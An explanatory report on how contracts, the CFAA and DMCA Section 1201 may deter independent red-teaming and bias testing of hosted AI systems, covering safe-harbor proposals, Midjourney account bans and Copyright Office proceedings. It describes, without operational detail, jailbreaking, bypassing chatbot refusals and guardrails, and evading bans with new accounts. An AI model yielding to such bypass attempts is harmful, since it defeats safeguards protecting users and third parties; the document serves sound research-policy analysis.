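# Legal risk and its effect on independent testing of AI systems: the evidence from researchers' surveys and open letters

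## Testing an AI system from outside, and the rules that can be used against it

Independent AI research is the testing of an AI system by people whom its developer neither employs nor directs. Many work at universities, but journalists, artists and nonprofit groups do it too. They mostly test generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures on request. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the image generator Midjourney. Some of the work is measurement, such as asking a chatbot the same question many times, changing one detail like a job applicant's name, and comparing the answers. Some of it is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or produce harmful output to find its faults. Testing for bias, discrimination, infringement or other harmful output is called trustworthiness research, whether or not the fault is a security flaw.

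Many of these researchers say they hold back because a company might sue them, a prosecutor might charge them or, most likely, they might lose their account. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief by some of the people who wrote the letter. Whether the fear is well founded depends on which rules apply to testers, and is a separate question from whether it has stopped much useful work.

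Developers test their own systems, and some invite chosen outsiders to test them before release. Klyman and colleagues object that the companies do not publish evaluations that anyone else can reproduce, so the public has to take the results on trust. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the paper behind the open letter, that an in-house team may also be too small or too uniform to represent users around the world. They list problems that outsiders have found in systems already on the market, including weaknesses in less widely written languages, leaks of private data and images that nearly copy other people's work. Both papers come from people who do this testing and want protection for it. That interest does little to weaken their argument that companies should not be the judges of their own systems, but it is a reason to treat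 their account of how frightened testers are with more caution.

### Hosted models and downloadable ones

A tester's exposure depends first on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers. Users reach it through a website, an app or an API, which lets their own software send questions and collect answers, and they generally need an account. The developer can monitor the questions, filter the answers and close the account. With a downloadable model, such as Meta's Llama 2, the developer releases the weights, which are the numbers that training produced. The researcher then runs the model on her own machine, without an account that could be closed.

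Longpre and colleagues report that in early 2024, most of the red-teaming they knew of focused on Llama models, partly for that reason, and on OpenAI's models, which were powerful, widely used and available through an API. They also compare hosted AI with older platforms. People can use a search engine without an account, and many posts on social networks are public, but nobody outside the company can look up what a chatbot told someone else. A tester who loses her account can therefore no longer observe the system she studies.

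Downloading a model solves only part of the problem, because researchers want to know about the product that millions of people use, which includes other layers around the model. When a hosted chatbot declines a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter caught the question, the model refused, or the interface cut the answer short. The developer may also change or retire the model during a study. A downloaded model does not change, and researchers can look inside it, but it comes without the surrounding product. It also comes with conditions. According to Longpre and colleagues, Llama 2's license ends a user's right to the model if its output becomes involved in intellectual property litigation.

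### What counts as a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people give up useful and probably lawful work because they fear a penalty. Legal risk has this effect on AI testing if four things are true. First, a rule exists that someone could use against the work. Second, researchers fear that someone may use it against them. Third, this fear leads them to drop a study, narrow it or move it to another system. Fourth, useful work is lost because nobody else does it.

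Each link needs its own evidence. Reading contracts and statutes is enough to establish the first. The second requires asking researchers, and those who answer surveys or sign letters may be more worried than those who do not. The third requires examples of studies that researchers abandoned or altered, and some reason to attribute the change to fear of a penalty rather than a shortage of money or time. The fourth is the hardest to establish because it concerns findings that nobody made.

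"Penalty" covers losing an account as well as being sued or prosecuted. This matters because a change in the law might remove the threat of prosecution but leave the company just as free to ban people. Longpre and colleagues use the term more loosely and include discouragement from "uncertain norms" in the field. A researcher who cannot tell whether her colleagues would approve of her publishing a flaw is under pressure, but no one is threatening her, so counting her would make the rules look more powerful than they are.

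### The contract

Anyone who opens an account to use a hosted AI system accepts a contract, the developer's terms of service, and with it a list of forbidden uses. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect from January 1, 2026, users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services". OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, which covers business and API customers, has almost the same wording. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of late November 2026, forbids users to intentionally bypass its products' guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", including by instructing a model to produce harmful output.

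Those last words allow for exceptions, though the policy gives a bias researcher little guidance on how to get one. It lists two programs through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, but none for discrimination testing. It does include a request that people report any biased answers they come across. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI had by 2024 extended a safe harbor to some academic research on model safety, but they found its scope unclear. A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects someone who meets stated conditions from a lawsuit, a prosecution or, in its technical form, a ban.

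Other developers write similar clauses. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited some form of platform abuse, which often included breaching guardrails. Davidson and colleagues concluded that independent tests of how easily guardrails give way would break the rules "red-teaming or not". They had the most trouble with Google's terms, which were scattered across several documents, making it hard to tell which rules applied to which product. They studied only documents and name interviews with affected researchers as future work, so the paper is good evidence of what the terms prohibit but not of how those terms affect researchers.

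Some clauses are very broad. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid any conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that could cover an accurate study that embarrasses the company. Anthropic may never interpret the clause that way, but a cautious university lawyer has to consider its literal wording.

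Only the company can enforce the contract, and it can impose its main sanction, loss of access, without going to court. Anthropic may warn a user, or slow down, suspend or close their account, if it suspects a violation. OpenAI may suspend a user whom it finds in breach, or whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI". Anthropic's consumer terms also require users to cover the company's losses and reasonable legal fees arising from a breach. OpenAI requires only businesses and organizations to cover costs, and only for claims that third parties bring. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out in time, but either side may still ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services".

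Longpre and colleagues know of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withhold most of the details to protect the people concerned, so no one else can count or check the cases. In the example they give, an artist found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", a finding published in 2024. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees and had difficulty starting again because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

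Midjourney's terms at the time warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read this as a threat against copyright research, though on its face the clause is aimed at infringers. They describe no case in which a developer sued a tester for breach of contract. They also found that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its policy. This gives testers some reassurance but no legal defense, because under the 2026 terms OpenAI can still enforce a rule that it previously chose not to enforce.

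### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Unlike a breach of contract, a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against unauthorized access to computers, can be prosecuted as a crime. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It covers any computer connected to the internet. A first offense of the basic kind carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime. Companies can also sue under the Act.

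A tester's legal risk depends largely on whether breaking a company's terms of service makes her access unauthorized. If it does, the company can make her testing a crime by changing those terms.

Academics who study discrimination took that question to court in June 2016, before anyone had charged them. Two plaintiffs remained by the end, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University. They planned to post fictitious jobs and candidates on hiring websites to see whether the sites' algorithms ranked people differently by race, gender or age. They would label the jobs and candidates as fictitious to avoid misleading anyone, but the study would still break the sites' terms, which prohibited false information or fake accounts.

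In March 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that such terms are long, subject to change and seldom read, so they give people poor notice of what might send them to prison. He added that treating a breach as a crime would risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction", and that courts must prefer the narrower reading of an ambiguous criminal statute. He concluded that a person accesses a computer without authorization only by getting around an "authentication gate", such as a password check, that establishes who is entitled to enter. Wilson and Mislove would not be doing this, because they would log in with the usernames and passwords they created for their test accounts and pay where payment was due.

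The judge then dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research. He noted that breaking the terms might still have consequences under civil law. He also left open what happens when a website tells a particular person in writing to stay away.

In *Sandvig*, the court found a credible threat of prosecution, but the case does not prove a chilling effect. The government argued that Wilson and Mislove did not fear prosecution and had already done research of this kind. Judge Bates replied that their feelings were irrelevant, since the legal test is whether a credible threat exists. A senior Justice Department official had testified that such a prosecution was not "impossible", though he did not expect it. Mislove testified that the risk to his students weighed on him, which is evidence for the second link. The case offers no evidence for the third link,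 because Wilson and Mislove still intended to carry out the study when they went to court.

Unlike a district court's ruling, a Supreme Court decision binds other courts. In June 2021, the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* by six votes to three. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up license plates in a police database for money. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed him to use it only for police work. The majority held that he had not violated the CFAA. Under this reading, a person exceeds authorized access by entering an area of a computer that is off limits to him, such as a folder he has no right to open, but not by viewing, for a forbidden reason, information he is entitled to see.

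That appears to put breaches of most terms of service outside the statute, since many of their clauses concern what a user may do with a system and why. But the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, points to the opinion's eighth footnote, where the Court declined to say whether only technical barriers can put an area off limits or whether a contract can too. One possible reading is that a written ban on entering a particular area might still count where a ban on a particular purpose does not. Another is that a company may be able to withdraw a person's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter.

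The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that breaching a website's terms, "without more", cannot make anyone liable in a civil suit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021). In the same case, as quoted by Judge Bates, the court said that a person can violate the Act once someone has explicitly revoked permission. So a tester who breaks a site's rules is fairly safe under the Act while her account is open, but not if she returns after the company has thrown her out.

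Neither *Sandvig* nor *Van Buren* involved a chatbot, so applying Judge Bates's test to one requires an inference, though a fairly easy one. A chatbot's refusal depends on what the user asks, not who she is, so it does not look like an authentication gate. Longpre and colleagues are more cautious and point to complexities in how the law treats attacks on AI models.

Most of their evidence that the danger is "not theoretical" comes from outside AI. They cite security researchers targeted under the CFAA, and one episode involving AI. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case on the allegation that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against an opponent with a large legal budget, which is different from suing a graduate student, but the episode does show that a leading developer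 was willing to call testing of its model hacking. Klyman and colleagues were still relying on the same examples in February 2025.

### Copyright locks and illegal content

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is usually applied to the encryption on a film or the copy protection in a program, but software is also copyrighted, so the controls around an AI model might in principle count as such locks. The owner can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges if the person acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. In 2024 the US Copyright Office took the view that common ways of testing AI do not by themselves violate the section, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports, but the Office refused to grant testers a formal exemption. Longpre and colleagues cite the section's effect on security researchers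 but name no case against someone testing an AI model.

Laws on illegal content apply whether or not a developer permits the testing. Longpre and colleagues warn that in some jurisdictions it can be a crime to knowingly make a model produce certain material, whatever the reason. The risk is greatest with systems that generate images or video, and child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. A conviction can mean prison. Because the state prosecutes, a developer that welcomed the research could promise not to sue but could not promise that nobody would be charged. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities when it detects it, including AI-generated material. Longpre and colleagues give no example of an AI tester being prosecuted. They propose that governments issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors,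 which may have to be written into statute.

### One study, step by step

Suppose a researcher in the United States wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to people with certain names. She opens an account in her own name and types in invented profiles that are identical except for the name. This carries little risk, because the account is genuine and Anthropic, for example, asks users to report bias. If she uses a script to submit ten thousand profiles through the ordinary website, she breaks the contract. Anthropic generally allows automated access only with an API key, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* forbid users from extracting output "automatically or programmatically", so the sensible course is to pay for the API.

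The chatbot declines some of her questions, which is not a problem because under Anthropic's policy, being blocked is not in itself a sign of a violation. But she suspects that the refusals hide the bias without removing it, so she bypasses them, which breaches her contract with either company. The CFAA is a remote risk at this stage. Her login is valid and she still has permission to use the system, so under the reasoning of *Sandvig* and *Van Buren*, breaking a term should not make her a criminal, although a careful lawyer would not promise this, given the Supreme Court's footnote. The Copyright Office's view of Section 1201 supports her.

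A company that notices a researcher's testing can close her account without having to prove anything. Any other project she ran from that account stops too. OpenAI takes appeals through its support team, and Anthropic also has an appeals procedure, but neither company's terms promise to reinstate someone who turns out to have been doing research.

The researcher's riskiest step is opening a second account to finish the study after she is banned. Anthropic's policy forbids users to get around a ban with another account, and forbids a colleague to lend her one. The Copyright Office does not regard the new account as a violation of Section 1201. Under the CFAA, however, she is now someone whose permission the company has withdrawn, not just a user who broke a rule. If the company withdrew it in a letter addressed to her, her situation is close to the one that Judge Bates expressly left undecided.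 She can argue that the company lets anyone sign up and that she logged in with the new account's own password. No court in the cases discussed here ruled on that argument for an AI system.

Publishing her results adds nothing to her exposure under the CFAA, because publication is not access to a computer. But it gives the company a signed account of how she broke its terms, first by getting past the refusals and then by coming back. With Anthropic, the clauses on reputational harm and on paying the company's costs would also become relevant. The criminal law on content does not apply to a study of career advice. If she had been testing whether an image generator would make sexual pictures of children, that law would have applied from the first successful request, before she had broken any other rule in a way that mattered.

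She could have run the whole study on a downloaded model. No company could then have banned her, so she would not have needed a second account, which created the most serious of her legal risks. But her results would have described that model instead of the chatbot people were asking for career advice.

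## The view that legal risk deters independent AI research

Longpre and colleagues make the fullest case that fear of penalties holds back AI testing, in a paper published alongside the open letter in March 2024. The 23 authors, most of them at American universities, write partly from their own experience of testing AI systems. They argue that rules written to stop misuse also stop honest testing, "whether intentional or not", but they do not accuse the companies of setting out to suppress research.

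### The argument

When a company's terms forbid users to make its chatbot write hate speech, they also forbid researchers to test how easily it will do so, because researchers have to try it to find out. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers' terms prohibited much of the work that had exposed weaknesses in AI systems, including jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get a model past its refusals. The terms that Davidson and colleagues read in late 2025 still prohibited much of this work.

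A researcher might go ahead despite the legal risk if she knew what the company would tolerate, but she usually cannot find out. OpenAI wrote in its publications policy that it was important for "the broader world" to be able to evaluate its products, but its usage policy did not explain which evaluations it would allow. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions and got no reply.

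If an AI company bans a researcher, she may have no way to appeal. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

Instead of testing without permission, researchers could apply to programs that some companies ran, which gave selected researchers free credits or deeper access to a model. Longpre and colleagues welcomed these programs but objected that the company decides who gets in and may prefer people who share its outlook. They report "a strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and say that applicants without connections might hear nothing, though they allow that a backlog could explain some of the silence. An impression among applicants is weak evidence of favoritism. Comparing acceptance rates for applicants with and without connections would provide better evidence, but the companies hold those figures.

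On this account, a researcher can either wait for a company that may never answer or break its rules and hope to avoid a penalty. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the risk of losing an account "may dissuade many researchers altogether". They fear a repeat of what happened with social networks. Platforms used their terms to control who could study them, and researchers then reported suspensions, cease-and-desist letters and a general fear of liability.

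The documents largely support the earlier steps of the argument, but its conclusion is about what researchers do, and the paper includes evidence that complicates it. Longpre and colleagues list some twenty published studies in which outsiders found weaknesses in released models, many by methods that developers' terms forbid. Several are by the paper's own authors, including one on jailbreaking GPT-4 in less widely used languages. The rules evidently did not stop this work. Longpre and colleagues reasonably reply that a healthier field would have produced more, but they do not estimate how much more.

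### What the authors recorded

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers as they stood in early 2024. The main results for a tester worried about penalties were these:

| Company | Promise of legal protection for testers | Detailed account of how it enforces its rules | Reasons given when it blocks a user | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research, scope unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
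| Google | None found | No | Some | None found |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | None found |
| Inflection | None found | No | Some | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only | No | No | None found |
| Midjourney | None found | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed stress testing if the tester reported the results | No | No | None found |

Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either company could decide afterwards that a researcher who had followed every instruction did not qualify.

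This comparison is the best-documented part of the paper, because it links its judgments to the companies' own pages. It is also old, and Anthropic, for example, has since set up an appeals procedure. OpenAI had widened its safe harbor in January 2024 after reading a draft of the paper, so at least one company was willing to change its policy when researchers pressed it.

In their entry for Midjourney, Longpre and colleagues credit the company with an appeals process, but their introduction describes the Midjourney case as one in which a researcher had no opportunity to appeal. They do not explain the discrepancy, but perhaps the process existed formally and not in practice.

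The paper's evidence for the effect on researchers comes from "informal discussions among authors and colleagues". It describes people who wait until someone else has tested a system, see what happens to that person, and then keep their own study within the same limits. Researchers might also choose tamer problems, such as attacks that produce offensive text instead of offensive pictures. Some share what they find only with close contacts because they do not know whether or how to publish it. Others are unsure whether to warn the company first, or whether it would reply.

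These descriptions are specific and believable, and they come closer to showing a chilling effect than anything in a contract could. But they give no counts, names or dates, and many describe what "can" or "may" happen. Longpre and colleagues call the sample imperfect because it leaves out people who were too worried to do safety research at all, which would understate the problem. The sample is just as likely to overstate it, because researchers who have had trouble with a company have more reason to join such a discussion and help write such a paper.

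### Reid Southen and Midjourney

The artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended was Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors. He had been testing whether Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images, and it did so readily. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which Marcus and Southen published in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024, includes some of the results, among them recognizable actors and characters from films, television and video games.

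Midjourney acted against Southen before the article appeared. His co-author Gary Marcus wrote that after Southen posted examples on X, the company revoked his privileges and wiped his history "before the day was done". Marcus took this as a sign of a guilty conscience. Southen opened new accounts, but Midjourney banned those too, and he lost the subscription fees.

Midjourney also changed its terms, though accounts differ on how. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for good-faith hackers, wrote the memorandum *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) with academics including Longpre. The memorandum quotes the academics' earlier statement that the new wording was the "come find You" threat. The news site DailyAI quotes a different addition, under which users may not "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and may face penalties if they do.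 Longpre and colleagues' paper mentions an update that added penalties and quotes the "come find You" clause separately, so the academics may have confused the two when they wrote to the Copyright Office.

A tester could say that the "come find You" clause was not aimed at her, but a ban on *trying* to violate copyright describes fairly well what Southen was doing when he asked the system for pictures it should not have been able to make. If the ban was the new wording, it was a more direct threat to copyright research than the clause his supporters usually quote.

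Midjourney did not need either clause to remove him. In 2026, ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarized Midjourney's rule as a right to ban anyone at any time, for any reason, without notice or a refund. It also recorded that Midjourney cut substantial sections from its terms that April.

The bans seem to be undisputed. Midjourney gave Southen no explanation, so its motive has to be inferred from the timing, but the inference is strong because the company banned him on the day he embarrassed it and then banned him again. The case is weaker evidence of a chilling effect, because fear did not stop Southen, who opened new accounts, carried on and published. Midjourney did obstruct his research and make it more expensive, and the bans may have deterred other people who saw what happened to him.

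### Tim Boucher's statement

In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, a 2024 statement for the Copyright Office, Tim Boucher, who works on online safety and makes art with generative AI, wrote that he had found a flaw in the latest version of a major image generator. He said it would produce large numbers of nonconsensual nude images, against the company's terms, and he thought others could use it to make fake nudes of real people.

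The company had no program for reporting flaws, no rewards for finding them and no private contact for discussing them. Boucher published his findings knowing this might break the company's terms. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the problem and wrote about it, and the company suspended his account without explanation or a chance to appeal. A second journalist then found the flaw was still there.

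Boucher does not name the company in his statement. The Daily Dot identified it as Midjourney and reported his claim that the company permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after the journalist's article came out on February 1. He told the outlet he had not set out to break any rules and had found the flaw while making pictures for another purpose.

Unlike Southen, Boucher stopped his research. He wrote that he could not check whether Midjourney had fixed the flaw, because opening a second account might make him liable under Section 1201 for getting around the suspension. He also said he was now "extremely reluctant" to do similar work on any other platform.

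By his own account, Boucher became afraid only after he published. He did not know at the time that Section 1201 might apply to him, and he says he would have kept quiet if he had. He wrote the statement with the Hacking Policy Council, which was asking for an exemption from Section 1201 and had an interest in presenting the risk as serious. If the Copyright Office's later view of new accounts is right, Boucher stopped because he feared a danger that Section 1201 did not pose. This would still be a chilling effect, but clear advice might have removed it as effectively as a new law.

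Both men lost their accounts after their findings became public, and neither describes being penalized while he was still testing privately. That timing fits a company protecting its reputation better than one enforcing its rules, and it suggests that researchers face the most pressure when they publish. Both cases involve Midjourney, so they are poor evidence of how OpenAI or Google would have behaved.

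### Testimony at the Copyright Office

Supporters of the exemption gave further examples at a hearing in April 2024. Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, said that he and others in his lab had thought about starting trustworthiness research on "open AI systems" (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing*, 2024). He almost certainly meant OpenAI's systems, given the unanswered email that he and his co-authors mention in their paper. The lab members read the terms, wrote to the company and heard nothing. They had "lingering concerns" about being sued, especially if they lost an account and opened another.

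Steven Englund, a lawyer representing film, music, news and video game trade groups, thought he had heard that the project "was discontinued". But Longpre had described a worry and had not said whether the lab went ahead. His testimony is good evidence that competent researchers feared legal trouble, but it is no evidence that they abandoned a study.

Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that organizes outside testing for its customers, described a problem that the paper does not cover. Testers may have a customer's permission to test a product built on another company's language model, but find a fault in the model itself, whose developer has not given them permission. Cohen told the U.S. Copyright Office that there had been "some concern" about whether to report such faults, but she gave no example of one that went unreported. If this happens, the loss is considerable, because the developer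 never hears about a fault that testers have already found.

The most useful evidence comes from *Masterkey*, a February 2024 paper on automated jailbreaking that the Hacking Policy Council cited. In it, Deng, Liu and colleagues explain that they ran only a small experiment because of "rate limit and account suspension risks". They were reporting a limitation of their method, not arguing for a legal exemption. They made the study smaller partly because they feared a penalty, but the rate limit would have restricted them even if the company had promised never to ban anyone, because it caps the number of questions a user can send. They do not mention lawsuits.

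### The two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises. One is a legal safe harbor, under which a developer would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy (its published rules for reporting flaws). The developer would treat the testing as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any of its own terms that would interfere with the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

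In return, the researcher would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She could study any behavior of the model, including behavior the usage policy forbids, but only in systems the developer had opened to testing. She could not disrupt the service or harm its users. If she came across other people's private data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

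The proposed safe harbor depends on who decides whether a researcher has kept to its conditions. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not have sole discretion. They borrow from an earlier proposal for social media research, which would protect anyone who follows the rules and leave them to justify their conduct in court if necessary. A malicious user would fail that test and get no protection. This is a good answer to the worry that a safe harbor would shelter criminals, but it leaves honest researchers with some uncertainty, because they may not learn whether they qualify until someone challenges them.

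A company's promise not to sue researchers would not stop it from banning them. Longpre and colleagues argue that without protection for accounts, honest researchers hold back from investigating weaknesses that malicious users are already exploiting. Their evidence supports this point more strongly than they state it, because it consists of suspensions rather than lawsuits. A promise not to sue would have spared Southen and Boucher some worry, but both would still have lost their accounts.

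The second promise, the technical safe harbor, is meant to fill this gap. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate researchers it had penalized by mistake. It could not reject a study for being against its interests. However, the developer would have difficulty telling a researcher from someone who only claims to be one, since their questions may look identical.

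Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways of doing this. In the first, the developer lets trusted outside bodies, such as universities or nonprofits, approve researchers in advance. Each body would be responsible for the people it approved and would have its own API keys, so that the developer could trace misuse back to it. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's data on social media users. In the second, the developer keeps control of approval but commits to an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

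In an appendix, they sketch a way to combine registration with appeals. Before starting, a researcher would register a plan listing her institution, topics, timetable and the rules she expected to break. If the company's systems flagged her account, its staff would look up the plan and check whether she belonged to a recognized research institution, whether her violations matched the plan, and whether she had broken the disclosure rules. The company could suspend an unregistered account. A registered researcher who lost her account anyway could appeal and get a decision in perhaps 30 days.

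This scheme might not have helped either of the people whose cases support it. The paper lists Southen without an institution, and Boucher calls himself an independent researcher, so both might have failed the first check. Both also published without the waiting period the disclosure rules would require, Boucher because Midjourney gave him nobody to report to. University researchers would gain the most from the scheme. The legal safe harbor is broader because it does not depend on affiliation, but it protects against legal action, the penalty testers have faced less often.

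Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their proposals for American law, that wider access is in tension with protecting companies' trade secrets, and that the possible effects on misuse need "more empirical analysis".

### Support from the Justice Department and Senator Warner

The companies could make both promises without any change in the law. The Hacking Policy Council and the academics also asked the Copyright Office to exempt trustworthiness research from Section 1201. The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section, their most important ally, wrote in a letter of April 15, 2024, quoted by the Council, that good-faith research on harmful AI output "should be similarly exempted from the DMCA's circumvention provisions", as security research already was. It warned that the existing exemption might not cover studies of bias and other faults that are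 not security flaws.

Senator Mark Warner wrote in support on May 24, urging the Copyright Office to consider extending the security exemption to "bias and other harmful outputs". He wanted any exemption to include clear indicators of good faith. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on these exemptions, also favored one for AI research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Office refused the exemption in October, attributing the harm to "third-party control of online platforms".

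The Justice Department's letter is strong evidence about the state of the law. The department's computer crime specialists thought that AI testers might lack a protection that security researchers had, so the fear is hard to dismiss as a layman's mistake. The letters provide little evidence on whether fear was stopping research. The passages that the Hacking Policy Council quotes from them describe a gap in the rules and the value of the work, but do not identify anyone who gave it up. The department's support is even slight evidence against a deterrent effect, since prosecutors who ask for an exemption are unlikely to be eager to charge the people it would cover.

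### The 2025 paper on reporting flaws

In March 2025, Longpre, Klyman and a larger group of co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which again called for safe harbors, now as part of a system for reporting flaws. They considered flaw reporting far less developed in AI than in software security. They proposed a standard form for flaw reports, with rules of engagement for the people who submit them. Developers would run disclosure programs that covered a wide range of faults and protected researchers from legal action. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

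This version of the argument depends less on researchers being afraid. Even if Boucher had been confident of his legal position, he would still have had nowhere to send his report. A company that sets up a proper reporting channel gets the report sooner and has less reason to treat whoever found the flaw as an enemy. It can do this without agreeing that its terms had frightened anyone. The proposal also requires more of developers than a promise to leave researchers alone, since somebody has to read the reports, reproduce the flaws and fix them.

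## The view that company control, not the law, is the obstacle: the US Copyright Office's refusal

Researchers asked for an exemption from Section 1201 and submitted evidence to support their request. In October 2024, Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the US Copyright Office, advised the Librarian of Congress to refuse it. She thought the research was valuable and probably lawful, and she accepted that companies were hindering it. But she concluded that they could do this because they ran the systems and wrote the contracts, and that they would have the same power without Section 1201.

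In more than thirty pages of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights argues that company control, not the law, holds back independent AI research. The Librarian followed her advice in a rule that the Library of Congress (2024) put into effect on October 28.

### Who asked for the exemption, and who objected

The Librarian of Congress can lift the ban on bypassing access controls for particular lawful uses, for three years at a time, through the triennial rulemaking. The ninth round began in June 2023. The Office sorted the requests for new exemptions into seven classes, with AI research as Proposed Class 4. That class began with a petition from one person, Jonathan Weiss, who wanted to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He suggested no wording for the rule and did not take part in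 the hearings.

HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and the policy firm OpenPolicy wanted to broaden the request to cover other harmful output, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Council and OpenPolicy also wanted it to cover AI systems that do not generate content. In the reply round, a group of academics joined them, including Klyman and several others who wrote the safe harbor paper. Together they argued that testers have to get past companies' account requirements, usage limits and output safeguards, and that fear of Section 1201 was one of the things stopping testers from doing so.

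No AI developer appears on the Office's list of opponents. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app makers, objected, as did the two organizations that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs and the entertainment trade groups that Steven Englund represented. They thought the request was far too broad. Englund said the exemption would reach "any computer under the sun". The disc licensors feared that people would use it to break the copy protection on films, because manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions. The opponents also thought it was too early to make a rule, since the technology was so new and legislators were still deciding how to govern it.

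Their most damaging objection was that nobody had identified a lock that researchers needed to break. The disc licensors said that supporters kept mentioning password-protected accounts, but that none of them proposed to get around a password. On this view the real barrier was the contract, and Englund told the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". He did not deny that worry about terms of service might be stopping projects, but he argued that an exemption would not revive them.

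### What the supporters had to prove

Anyone who wants an exemption from the ban on circumvention has to establish four things: the works behind the digital lock include some that copyright protects; the intended use is probably lawful under copyright; there is real harm, or harm is likely within the next three years; and the ban is the cause of that harm.

The standard of proof is "more likely than not", the ordinary standard in civil cases, but the rules on what counts as harm make it harder to meet. The House committee that designed the process wanted "distinct, verifiable and measurable impacts", and the guidance from Congress excludes "mere inconveniences" and "individual cases". Anyone who relies on a prediction of future harm needs especially strong evidence. The supporters carry the burden of proof because they are best placed to know what has happened to them.

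The decision has two limits as evidence about AI testing. To refuse the exemption, Perlmutter only had to find that researchers had not proved their case, so her refusal does not show that she thought they were unafraid. She told all the unsuccessful petitioners that they had not proved their case and could return in the next round with more evidence. The Librarian also has no power to release anyone from a contract or another statute, so granting the exemption in full would not have changed the terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

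The supporters did well on the first two requirements, and Perlmutter's refusal did not rest on disapproval of red-teaming. She found it likely that copyright protects at least some of the programs around a model, such as the interface and the filters, though she called the record on this point thin and was not sure that users of a hosted system ever reach the model itself. If the testing did copy anything, she thought all four fair use factors would favor the researchers, who publish findings about a system rather than offer a substitute for it.

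Before turning to causation, Perlmutter narrowed the request to generative AI systems hosted by a company, because the evidence covered only those. The supporters had cited research on downloadable models like Llama 2, but no case in which that research had run into trouble. She quoted the safe harbor paper's point that people who test these models have no account to lose. The supporters had also given no example of someone testing the AI inside a phone or a television.

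That gap may have deprived them of their best legal argument. Section 1201 lists decryption as a form of circumvention, so a researcher who had to decrypt a model stored on her own phone would be doing something much closer to what Congress prohibited than one who types questions into a website. The U.S. Copyright Office did not hear from any researchers who had to decrypt a model in this way, if any exist.

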